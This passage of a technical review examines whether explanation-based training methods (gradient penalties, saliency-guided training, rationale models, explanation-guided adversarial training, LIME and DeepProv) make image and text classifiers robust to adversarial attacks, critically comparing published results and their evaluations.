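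They provide some evidence against gradient masking, because adversarial examples made on the penalised networks fooled all the other networks, so the gradients must have pointed in a useful direction. However, they did not use a gradient-free attack.

In a pilot study, 11 people looked at altered digits and named the most plausible label. They chose the attacker's target label for 16.4% of the handwritten digits made to fool a penalised network, compared with 2.0% for an undefended one. For house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. This is encouraging because it suggests that the attacker had to change the digit's visible shape to fool the penalised network, but the study is too small to confirm this.

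Finlay and Oberman used a stronger test on 1,000 images per dataset. They ran PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, the gradient-free Boundary Attack and an attack that searches along the class boundary, and kept the smallest successful change to each image. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images misclassified:

| Training | Unaltered | Changes up to 2/255 | Changes up to 8/255 | Hours of training |
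|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, at 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, at 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 12.1 |

The penalty does protect the network, and it takes less than half the training time of adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about 5 points better, but at a perturbation size of 8/255, the network adversarially trained for that size was almost 13 points better.

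PGD found the smallest change for most images, but another attack did so for a significant share, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated the networks' robustness. Because the evaluation used the best of four attacks, masking is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The flip-distance bound is less reliable in practice, because $\omega$ has to be estimated from samples. According to the bound, at most 55.3% of images were vulnerable at 8/255, but the attacks succeeded on 58.7%.

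On ImageNet, the strongest penalty gave little protection against perturbations of up to 8/255. The correct class was missing from the network's top five predictions for 95.9% of images.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports much better results on ImageNet with a Swin transformer, a more recent kind of image classifier. Under AutoAttack with changes of up to 4/255, the penalised model classified 51.6% of images correctly, compared with 56.1% for an adversarially trained model and 0% for an ordinary one. On unaltered images, the penalised model was slightly more accurate than the adversarially trained one, at 77.8% to 77.2%. Each training batch took 63% as long as in adversarial training.

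They trace many of the earlier failures to ReLUs, whose jumping gradients keep training from reliably reducing the penalty. They tested this with a ResNet-50:

| ResNet-50 | Penalty: unaltered | Penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ReLUs | 16.9% | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| With GELUs, a smooth alternative | 60.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

Finlay and Oberman used ReLUs and still did fairly well on CIFAR-10, perhaps because they didn't compute the penalty's gradient exactly. Instead, they compared the error at the input with the error a short step away, which also penalises a sudden rise between the two points. For L∞ attacks that step is a small FGSM perturbation, so their method is close to adversarial training.

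Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also ran the most thorough checks for masking, which is very unlikely to explain all of their results. They used AutoAttack's gradient-free search, and doubling the number of steps in its other searches lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points. Examples transferred from the adversarially trained model left the penalised model's accuracy at 63.6%, compared with 54% when the same attack was made directly on the penalised model. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the perturbations grew.

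*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes a penalty that takes less computation and covers only a few directions. For a network with 784 inputs, seven directions accounted for about two thirds of the effect of adversarial perturbations. Adversarial examples transferred from another model were again weaker than those made directly against the network, which is a sign of genuine robustness. However, adversarial training with many steps was substantially better against large perturbations.

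### Sensible maps with and without robustness

The saliency maps of robust models tend to look like the input image, with high values along the edges of objects. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) links this resemblance to robustness but finds that the connection holds strictly only for linear models. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested whether training a model to produce such maps would make it robust.

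Training the gradient of the class score to match the image's edges let the Swin transformer classify 35.0% of images correctly under AutoAttack, without any penalty on the gradient's size. Training the saliency map (the gradient's absolute values) instead made the map match the edges but didn't make the model robust. The network had learned a gradient that flipped rapidly between positive and negative, and taking absolute values hid the flips.

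### Saliency-guided training

Saliency-guided training needs neither an expert nor a direct penalty on gradients. Ismail and colleagues introduced it in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) to make saliency maps less noisy. It repeats four steps:

1. Compute the input gradient for each training example and sort the features by its size.
2. Replace a fixed share of the features, those with the lowest gradients, with random values to get a masked input $\tilde x$.
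3. Compute the ordinary error plus a penalty on the difference between the model's outputs for the two inputs, $\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde x)\bigr)$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the total.

The model learns to ignore features it hardly used, which should help only a little against attacks. In the linear model with weights (3, −1, 2), suppose training sets the weight of −1 to 0 and adjusts the bias to keep the score at 1.5. The sum of absolute weights falls from 6 to 5, and the flip distance rises from 0.25 to 0.30. The attacker can still use the two features with the largest weights.

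Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, report a much larger benefit. On MNIST, with FGSM changes of up to 0.25, an ordinary network classified 27.9% of digits correctly. Saliency-guided networks reached 51.8% when training masked 30% of the features and 44.3% when it masked half. Under PGD at 0.2, accuracy rose from 16.4% to 49.1%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under FGSM at 0.025 rose by more than 20 points.

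*Does Saliency-Based Training Bring Robustness for Deep Neural Networks in Image Classification?* (Karkehabadi, 2023) had found the opposite on the same two datasets. Saliency-guided networks were slightly less accurate on unaltered images (98.8% versus 99.3% on MNIST) and did worse under FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks. The two studies used different networks for MNIST. They also masked different shares of the features: Karkehabadi always masked half, while Guesmi and colleagues masked only 10% or 20% on CIFAR-10. But masking half also helped in the 2024 MNIST test, so the share of masked features can't explain the whole disagreement.

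Neither study used a gradient-free attack or adversarial examples transferred from other models. This matters more for the positive result, because gradient masking makes a defence look better than it is. Saliency-guided training pushes many gradients towards zero, which is a reason to suspect masking, though not proof of it.

The 2024 comparison with adversarial training is also doubtful. Under the same PGD attack, the adversarially trained network classified only 8.3% of digits correctly, half as many as the undefended network. It had trained on single-step FGSM examples, which can produce a network that resists FGSM but few other attacks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found this with a Swin transformer, which reached 52% accuracy against FGSM but under 10% against PGD with 100 steps. The saliency-guided tests give little reason to expect protection until someone repeats them with AutoAttack.

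### Rationale models and inserted sentences

Some text models select an explanation first and then base the prediction on it. A rationaliser selects words or sentences from the input as a rationale, and a predictor makes the prediction from the rationale alone. If an attacker inserts a distracting sentence, the rationaliser might leave it out, and the predictor would never receive it.

*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this on five tasks: checking facts (FEVER), answering questions (MultiRC and SQuAD), and judging beer and hotel reviews. Adding random words and sentences from Wikipedia lowered scores by only 1 or 2 points. The stronger attack inserted a sentence that resembled the task's text but didn't change the right answer, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive review of a beer.

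They compared a model that reads the whole text with two rationale models, VIB, which samples its selections at random during training, and SPECTRA, which computes them without randomness. They also trained VIB with rationales marked by people. The table gives scores before and after the attack, which are F1 scores for SQuAD and accuracies in per cent for the rest:

| Task | Whole text | VIB | SPECTRA | VIB with human rationales |
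|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 | – |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 | – |

Chen and colleagues conclude that rationale models are generally more robust on four of the five tasks, because their scores fall less under attack. Their advantage is less clear in the scores after the attack. Both rationale models score far higher than the whole-text model on beer reviews, and VIB scores higher on FEVER, but the models score almost the same on MultiRC. On SQuAD, the whole-text model still has the highest score, and the rationale models' scores fall less partly because they started lower.

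Hotel reviews show how the approach fails. The task was to judge cleanliness, and VIB included the adjective from the inserted sentence in its rationale 98.5% of the time when the sentence called a car "dirty" or "clean", compared with half the time when it used "old" or "new". The effect also depended on where the sentence was inserted. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last.

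The attack doesn't use the model at all, so gradient masking can't explain the gains. This also makes the attack mild, and Chen and colleagues expect that strong gradient-based attacks would probably break all the models.

Training VIB with human rationales didn't help against the attack. Its scores after the attack were nearly the same with and without them. The scores fell by 3 to 9 points more with rationales, mostly because they started higher. The model trained with rationales selected the correct evidence more often, but it also selected the inserted sentence more often.

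Labelling the text to ignore worked better. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and trained the rationaliser to leave them out. On FEVER, accuracy under attack rose from 82.6% to 87.0% for VIB and from 81.4% to 86.1% for the version with human rationales. VIB selected the correct evidence and left out the attack in 65% of cases, up from 32%, even though the inserted sentences were unrelated to the topic and the attack sentences imitated it.

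## Training experiments that add explanations to adversarial training

Gradient penalties mostly failed to match adversarial training. Adding an explanation term to adversarial training is worthwhile only if the combination beats adversarial training alone.

Adversarial training looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr],$$

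where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training inputs $x$ with correct classes $y$. The inner part finds the perturbation $\delta$ within the limit ε that raises the error $\ell$ most. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case error.

For a linear model, the inner part can be solved exactly. With weights (3, −1, 2), a score of 1.5 and ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation lowers the score by 0.6, so training reduces the error computed at a score of 0.9. In general, the worst-case score of a positive example is $f(x)-\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Adversarial training of a linear model therefore already penalises large gradients, even without an explanation term.

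Deep networks have no such formula, so developers approximate the worst perturbation, usually with about ten steps of PGD. A single FGSM step can be too weak. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with single FGSM steps at a perturbation size of 12/255 classified 80% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none under AutoAttack.

In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a standard baseline that used ten-step PGD at 8/255 correctly classified about 84% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 44% to 52% of attacked ones, depending on the attack. The leading models do much better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. As of July 2026, the leaderboard's most robust CIFAR-10 model had 75.3% accuracy under attack at 8/255 and 93.6% on unaltered images.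 For CIFAR-100, the figures were 44.8% and 75.1%. However, the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

### Explanation-guided adversarial training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, add several conditions on Grad-CAM maps. If $\Phi(x)$ is the map for an image $x$, and $x'$ is the image after a PGD attack, their loss is the sum of four terms:

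1. The ordinary classification error on $x$.
2. An adversarial term, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\bigr)+0.2\,\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\rVert_2$, with a weight of 0.5. It penalises the attack for changing either the predicted probabilities or the map.
3. An alignment term, which penalises differences between the map $\Phi(x)$ and a mask $M(x)$ that marks where the map should be bright.
4. A mixing term. It blends two images of the same class and requires the right class for the blend, along with a map that is the same blend of the two original maps. It also penalises maps that highlight too much.

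In earlier work, people often made the mask by outlining the relevant object. Chen and colleagues instead use a greyscale copy of the image, which requires no manual outlining. They argue that it brings out contrast and the edges of objects. But a greyscale copy records brightness, so for a black dog on snow, the mask directs the model's attention to the snow.

They also claim a theoretical advantage over adversarial training alone. Suppose two images show the same object against backgrounds that differ by $\Delta$. The model's outputs for the two then differ by at most

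$$\lVert\nabla_{\mathrm{bg}}f\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert+\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2,$$

where $\nabla_{\mathrm{bg}}f$ is the gradient on the background pixels and κ limits how fast the gradient can change. The claim that their models are "provably" more stable depends on their training making both quantities smaller than adversarial training does, and they assert this without proving it.

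The assumptions don't fit the experiments well either. The bound requires a gradient that changes smoothly, but gradients jump in ReLU networks such as the ResNet-50 that Chen and colleagues trained. It also assumes that the map is the input gradient, whereas the training stabilises a Grad-CAM map. An attacker can also change the object as well as the background.

A second theorem limits how much the error under attack can grow between the training data and new data. The limit contains one constant for how fast the outputs can change and another for how fast the maps can change. The second constant is there only because of the explanation term, so the theorem supports adding that term only if training shrinks the constants enough to compensate.

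### What the explanation terms contribute

Chen and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of images. Four are the photo collections in VLCS, with about 25,000 images in five classes. The other four come from wildlife cameras at different locations, with about 11,000 images in ten classes. The main attack was ten-step PGD with ε = 0.02, or about five brightness levels.

Accuracy on unaltered images stayed close to that of ordinary training (85.2% against 86.0% at one camera location, for example). Accuracy under attack was far higher than with any of the seven other methods tested. On the LabelMe photographs it was 55.7%, compared with 7.3% for the next best method. However, the comparison did not include plain adversarial training with PGD. Most of the gain seems to come from the adversarial term, because without it accuracy under attack fell to between 4% and 36% on seven of the eight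 datasets.

The most useful test removes only the alignment term. The next table compares accuracy under attack and two measures of the explanations. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the correct class's probability after removing the most important features, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those features remain, so lower is better. Each cell gives the figure without the alignment term and then with it:

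| Dataset | Accuracy under attack (%) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 97.3 → 98.2 | 3.4 → 9.7 | 23.7 → 1.4 |
| LabelMe | 55.7 → 55.7 | 26.3 → 19.7 | 8.2 → 13.8 |
| SUN09 | 55.2 → 52.2 | 23.5 → 16.4 | 25.2 → 34.2 |
| VOC2007 | 47.6 → 45.2 | 24.8 → 25.7 | 19.3 → 29.6 |
| Camera 38 | 54.3 → 54.5 | 63.5 → 62.8 | 30.8 → 26.3 |
| Camera 43 | 49.6 → 48.3 | 60.5 → 57.0 | 41.9 → 65.5 |
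| Camera 46 | 42.8 → 42.4 | 37.7 → 58.4 | 33.1 → 52.1 |
| Camera 100 | 62.4 → 55.3 | 59.7 → 86.5 | 43.2 → 51.3 |

On average, the alignment term lowered accuracy under attack from 58.1% to 56.5%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that removing the term can increase robustness, but they say that keeping it significantly improves the explanations. The table doesn't support this, because comprehensiveness improved on four datasets and got worse on four, and sufficiency got worse on six.

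Chen and colleagues call the version without alignment "AT-only", but it still contains the conditions that keep the maps stable under attack and under blending. Those conditions might help. Testing this would require removing them too, and the researchers don't report that comparison.

Better masks might also help. Chen and colleagues trained a model on one image collection and tested it on photographs from another, VOC2007. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 56.8% when they replaced the greyscale copies with masks made by people. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) found that masks learned during training beat fixed ones, including greyscale copies. Both comparisons measured accuracy on unaltered images, so they show that masks can help against misleading cues but not that they help against attacks.

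The attacks were only moderately strong. The researchers correctly ran PGD with the defended model's own gradients, and they also tried FGSM, momentum FGSM, and an attack that makes changes consistent with the image's content. When they doubled the perturbation limit to 0.04, accuracy under PGD on the wildlife images fell to about 10–20%. They didn't use AutoAttack or a gradient-free search, which would have helped rule out gradient masking. RobustBench doesn't cover these datasets, so there is no leading result to compare with.

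### Using LIME to choose what to suppress

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use LIME to decide which features a model should stop relying on. They start with an ordinary ResNet-18 and repeat four steps:

1. Compute LIME attributions for the training images.
2. Mark a feature as spurious if its attribution is high but a separate ResNet-50 gives it little importance, if its gradient is too large, or if its attribution varies too much when the image changes slightly.
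3. Set the spurious features to zero in the training images.
4. Retrain with the loss $\ell_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{adv}}+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{reg}}$. The three terms are the ordinary error, the error on FGSM examples, and the average squared gradient on the spurious features.

The ResNet-50 serves as the standard for what is relevant, so people don't have to mark relevant features by hand. But an ordinary ResNet-50 is easy to fool, so a feature's relevance to it is weak evidence that the feature is safe to rely on.

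Wang and colleagues give a lower bound on the flip distance, which is the lead of the correct class divided by the size of the gradient. They leave the spurious features out of the gradient, on the grounds that training has made their gradients small. But an attacker can change thousands of these features at once, and the small effects add up. Suppose the lead is 0.1, the gradients on the normal features add up to 1 in absolute value, and 3,000 spurious pixel values each have a gradient of 0.001. The formula gives an L∞ flip distance of 0.1. In a linear model the true distance would be 0.1/(1 + 3) = 0.025, so the formula isn't a valid lower bound.

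The next table shows the measured accuracies:

| Images and attack | Ordinary model | Refined model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM at 0.01 | 54.3% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM at 0.03 | 22.0% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD at 0.01 | 44.1% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM at 0.01 | 30.4% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM at 0.03 | 11.4% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD at 0.01 | 23.1% | 42.0% |

These gains can't be credited to LIME, because only the refined model trained on FGSM examples, and adversarial training alone would likely produce a large improvement. Wang and colleagues mention ablation studies in their conclusion but report none. They describe the loss of accuracy on unaltered images as minimal. They support their claim of better explanations with example maps instead of a measurement.

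A limit of 0.03 is slightly below 8/255, so the results can be roughly compared with other work. The refined model's 50.1% accuracy under one-step FGSM is within the plain PGD baseline's range of 44% to 52%. It is far below the leading CIFAR-10 model's 75.3% under the much stronger AutoAttack, although that model is much larger. On CIFAR-100, the refined model reaches 24.6% under FGSM, while the leading model reaches 44.8% under AutoAttack.

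Wang and colleagues also attacked images from CIFAR-10-C, which consists of CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur or weather effects. The refined model classified 87.2% of them correctly under FGSM at 0.01, compared with 72.6% of the clean originals under the same attack. Damaging the images should make them harder to classify, so the two tests probably used different models or settings. On foggy images, accuracy at 0.03 was 57.5% under FGSM but only 2.0% under PGD, so the defence may depend heavily on the attacker taking a single step.

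### Repairing a network after training

Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025), in *DeepProv*, don't retrain the model or change its weights. They change the outputs of selected units while the network is running:

1. Run the trained network on normal and adversarial inputs and record which units are active, how strongly, and how they are connected. The record for one input is called an inference provenance graph.
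2. Train a second network to tell the graphs of normal inputs from those of adversarial ones.
3. Compute attributions for the second network's decisions, to find the units and connections that matter most to them.
4. Choose repairs. If a unit is active only during attacks, switch it off. If its output differs between normal and adversarial inputs, replace the output with a value typical of normal inputs.
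5. Keep the repairs that gain more accuracy under attack than they lose on normal inputs.

DeepProv does use attributions, but they score hidden units rather than parts of an input, so they aren't explanations in the sense used so far. Each score measures how much a unit contributes to another network's classification of an input as adversarial or not, and DeepProv compares the scores across many inputs. The recorded unit outputs are internal measurements, like those that kernel density uses.

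On image classifiers, Ben Hmida and colleagues compared DeepProv with ARLS, an adversarial training method from 2024. APGD-DLR is one of the self-adjusting PGD attacks in AutoAttack:

| Network and attack | Undefended | DeepProv | ARLS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 5.3% | 73.1% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| MNIST, PGD | 3.5% | 73.8% | 73.4% | 92.1% |
| MNIST, APGD-DLR | 40.6% | 62.8% | 79.2% | 85.7% |
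| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, FGSM | 11.1% | 64.7% | 34.7% | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, PGD | 7.2% | 63.3% | 35.2% | 45.2% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, APGD-DLR | 3.0% | 26.3% | 13.2% | 23.1% |

DeepProv lowered accuracy on normal images by less than one percentage point on MNIST and by two to four points on the ResNet-18. It also improved two malware classifiers. On one, it raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to 84%, close to the 86% for ARLS.

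The ResNet-18 results depend on a detector that applies the repairs only to suspicious images. Ben Hmida and colleagues added it because repairing every input worked poorly on that network. An attacker who gets past the detector faces the original, undefended network. The researchers report no attack designed for the detector or the repaired network, so the table's results apply to attackers who don't know about the defence.

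The repairs also depend on knowing which attack to expect. On MNIST, repairs chosen with APGD-DLR examples raised accuracy under that attack to 62.8% but left it at 9.2% under FGSM and 6.2% under PGD. Repairs chosen with FGSM examples worked just as well against PGD but raised accuracy under the gradient-free Square attack only from 38.4% to 40.5%.

The CIFAR-10 figures are hard to compare with the leaderboard because the paper says only that perturbations were at most 0.3, which is about 76 brightness steps and nearly ten times the usual limit. ARLS did surprisingly badly, given that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a large network from the same work as first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, although Bunzel puts a different model first. The small network and the unusual perturbation limit may explain ARLS's poor result, but they also make DeepProv's lead over ARLS weak evidence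 that DeepProv beats good adversarial training.

It is also unclear what the attributions add. DeepProv can choose units from their activity alone, but Ben Hmida and colleagues don't compare this with choosing them by attribution. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives a more conventional evaluation of a defence that changes unit outputs. It adds its method to adversarial training, tests it with AutoAttack and other attacks at 8/255, and reports a gain of 5 points on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. This gain is much smaller than DeepProv's, but the baseline was already robust.

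### Adversarial training makes maps that people prefer

Adversarial training may improve explanation maps more reliably than explanations improve adversarial training. Two rating studies compared maps from an ordinary model, an adversarially trained model, and an adversarially trained model with a modified design.

In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, six radiologists rated gradient maps for 100 chest X-rays, 100 knee MRI images and 100 CT images of the lungs. A score of 0 meant that the map was unrelated to the disease, and a score of 5 meant that it clearly pointed to the disease. The modified model used separate normalisation layers for real and adversarial images during training. These layers rescale the outputs inside a network, and using the same ones for both kinds of image seems to make the model less accurate on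 real images.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps for ten pictures of clothing and ten CIFAR-10 photographs. The students rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They didn't know which model had produced each map. One model was modified to blur its feature maps slightly after an early layer.

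| Ratings | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, X-rays | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Radiologists, MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Radiologists, CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |
| Students, enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Students, trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58% chose the blurred model's map as the easiest to understand, 27% chose the map from plain adversarial training, and 15% chose the ordinary model's map.

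Adversarial training clearly improved the radiologists' ratings of the maps, but the best average was only 2.69, between a "doubtful" and a "definite partial" link to the disease. The radiology researchers leave open whether such maps lead to better diagnoses.

People may also prefer a map that is no more accurate about the model. For the clothing pictures, a measure of how well the gradient maps identify the pixels that drive the prediction was 0.22 for the ordinary model, 0.21 after adversarial training and 0.23 with blurring. Adversarial training made the maps less stable in one respect, because they changed more for a given change in the model's scores, and blurring reversed part of this effect.

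### Why better maps need not cause robustness

Robust models tend to have better-looking maps, but improving the maps may not make a model robust, because adversarial training can produce both effects without one causing the other. Training on worst-case perturbations shrinks the gradient on any pixel that contributes little to the right answer. This removes specks from the map and makes changes to those pixels less useful to an attacker.

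The radiology researchers tested whether training on any kind of altered image would have the same effect. One radiologist rated 100 X-ray maps from models trained with random noise, giving average scores of 1.14 for weak noise and 1.35 for strong noise, compared with 2.14 for adversarial training. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single rater, but it suggests that training on worst-case changes matters. It doesn't show that the improved maps contribute to robustness.

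To test that, researchers have to change the maps while keeping the rest of the adversarial training the same. Blurring comes close to doing this, and it raised the students' ratings, but accuracy under attack fell from 54.3% to 53.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.7% to 66.8% on the clothing pictures. Chen and colleagues' alignment term is a more direct attempt to make a model robust through its maps, but accuracy under attack was slightly higher without it.

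A condition on explanations can still increase robustness if it changes the gradients that an attacker uses. Robustness increased when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a model's gradients to follow the edges in the image, but not when they trained only the gradients' absolute values.
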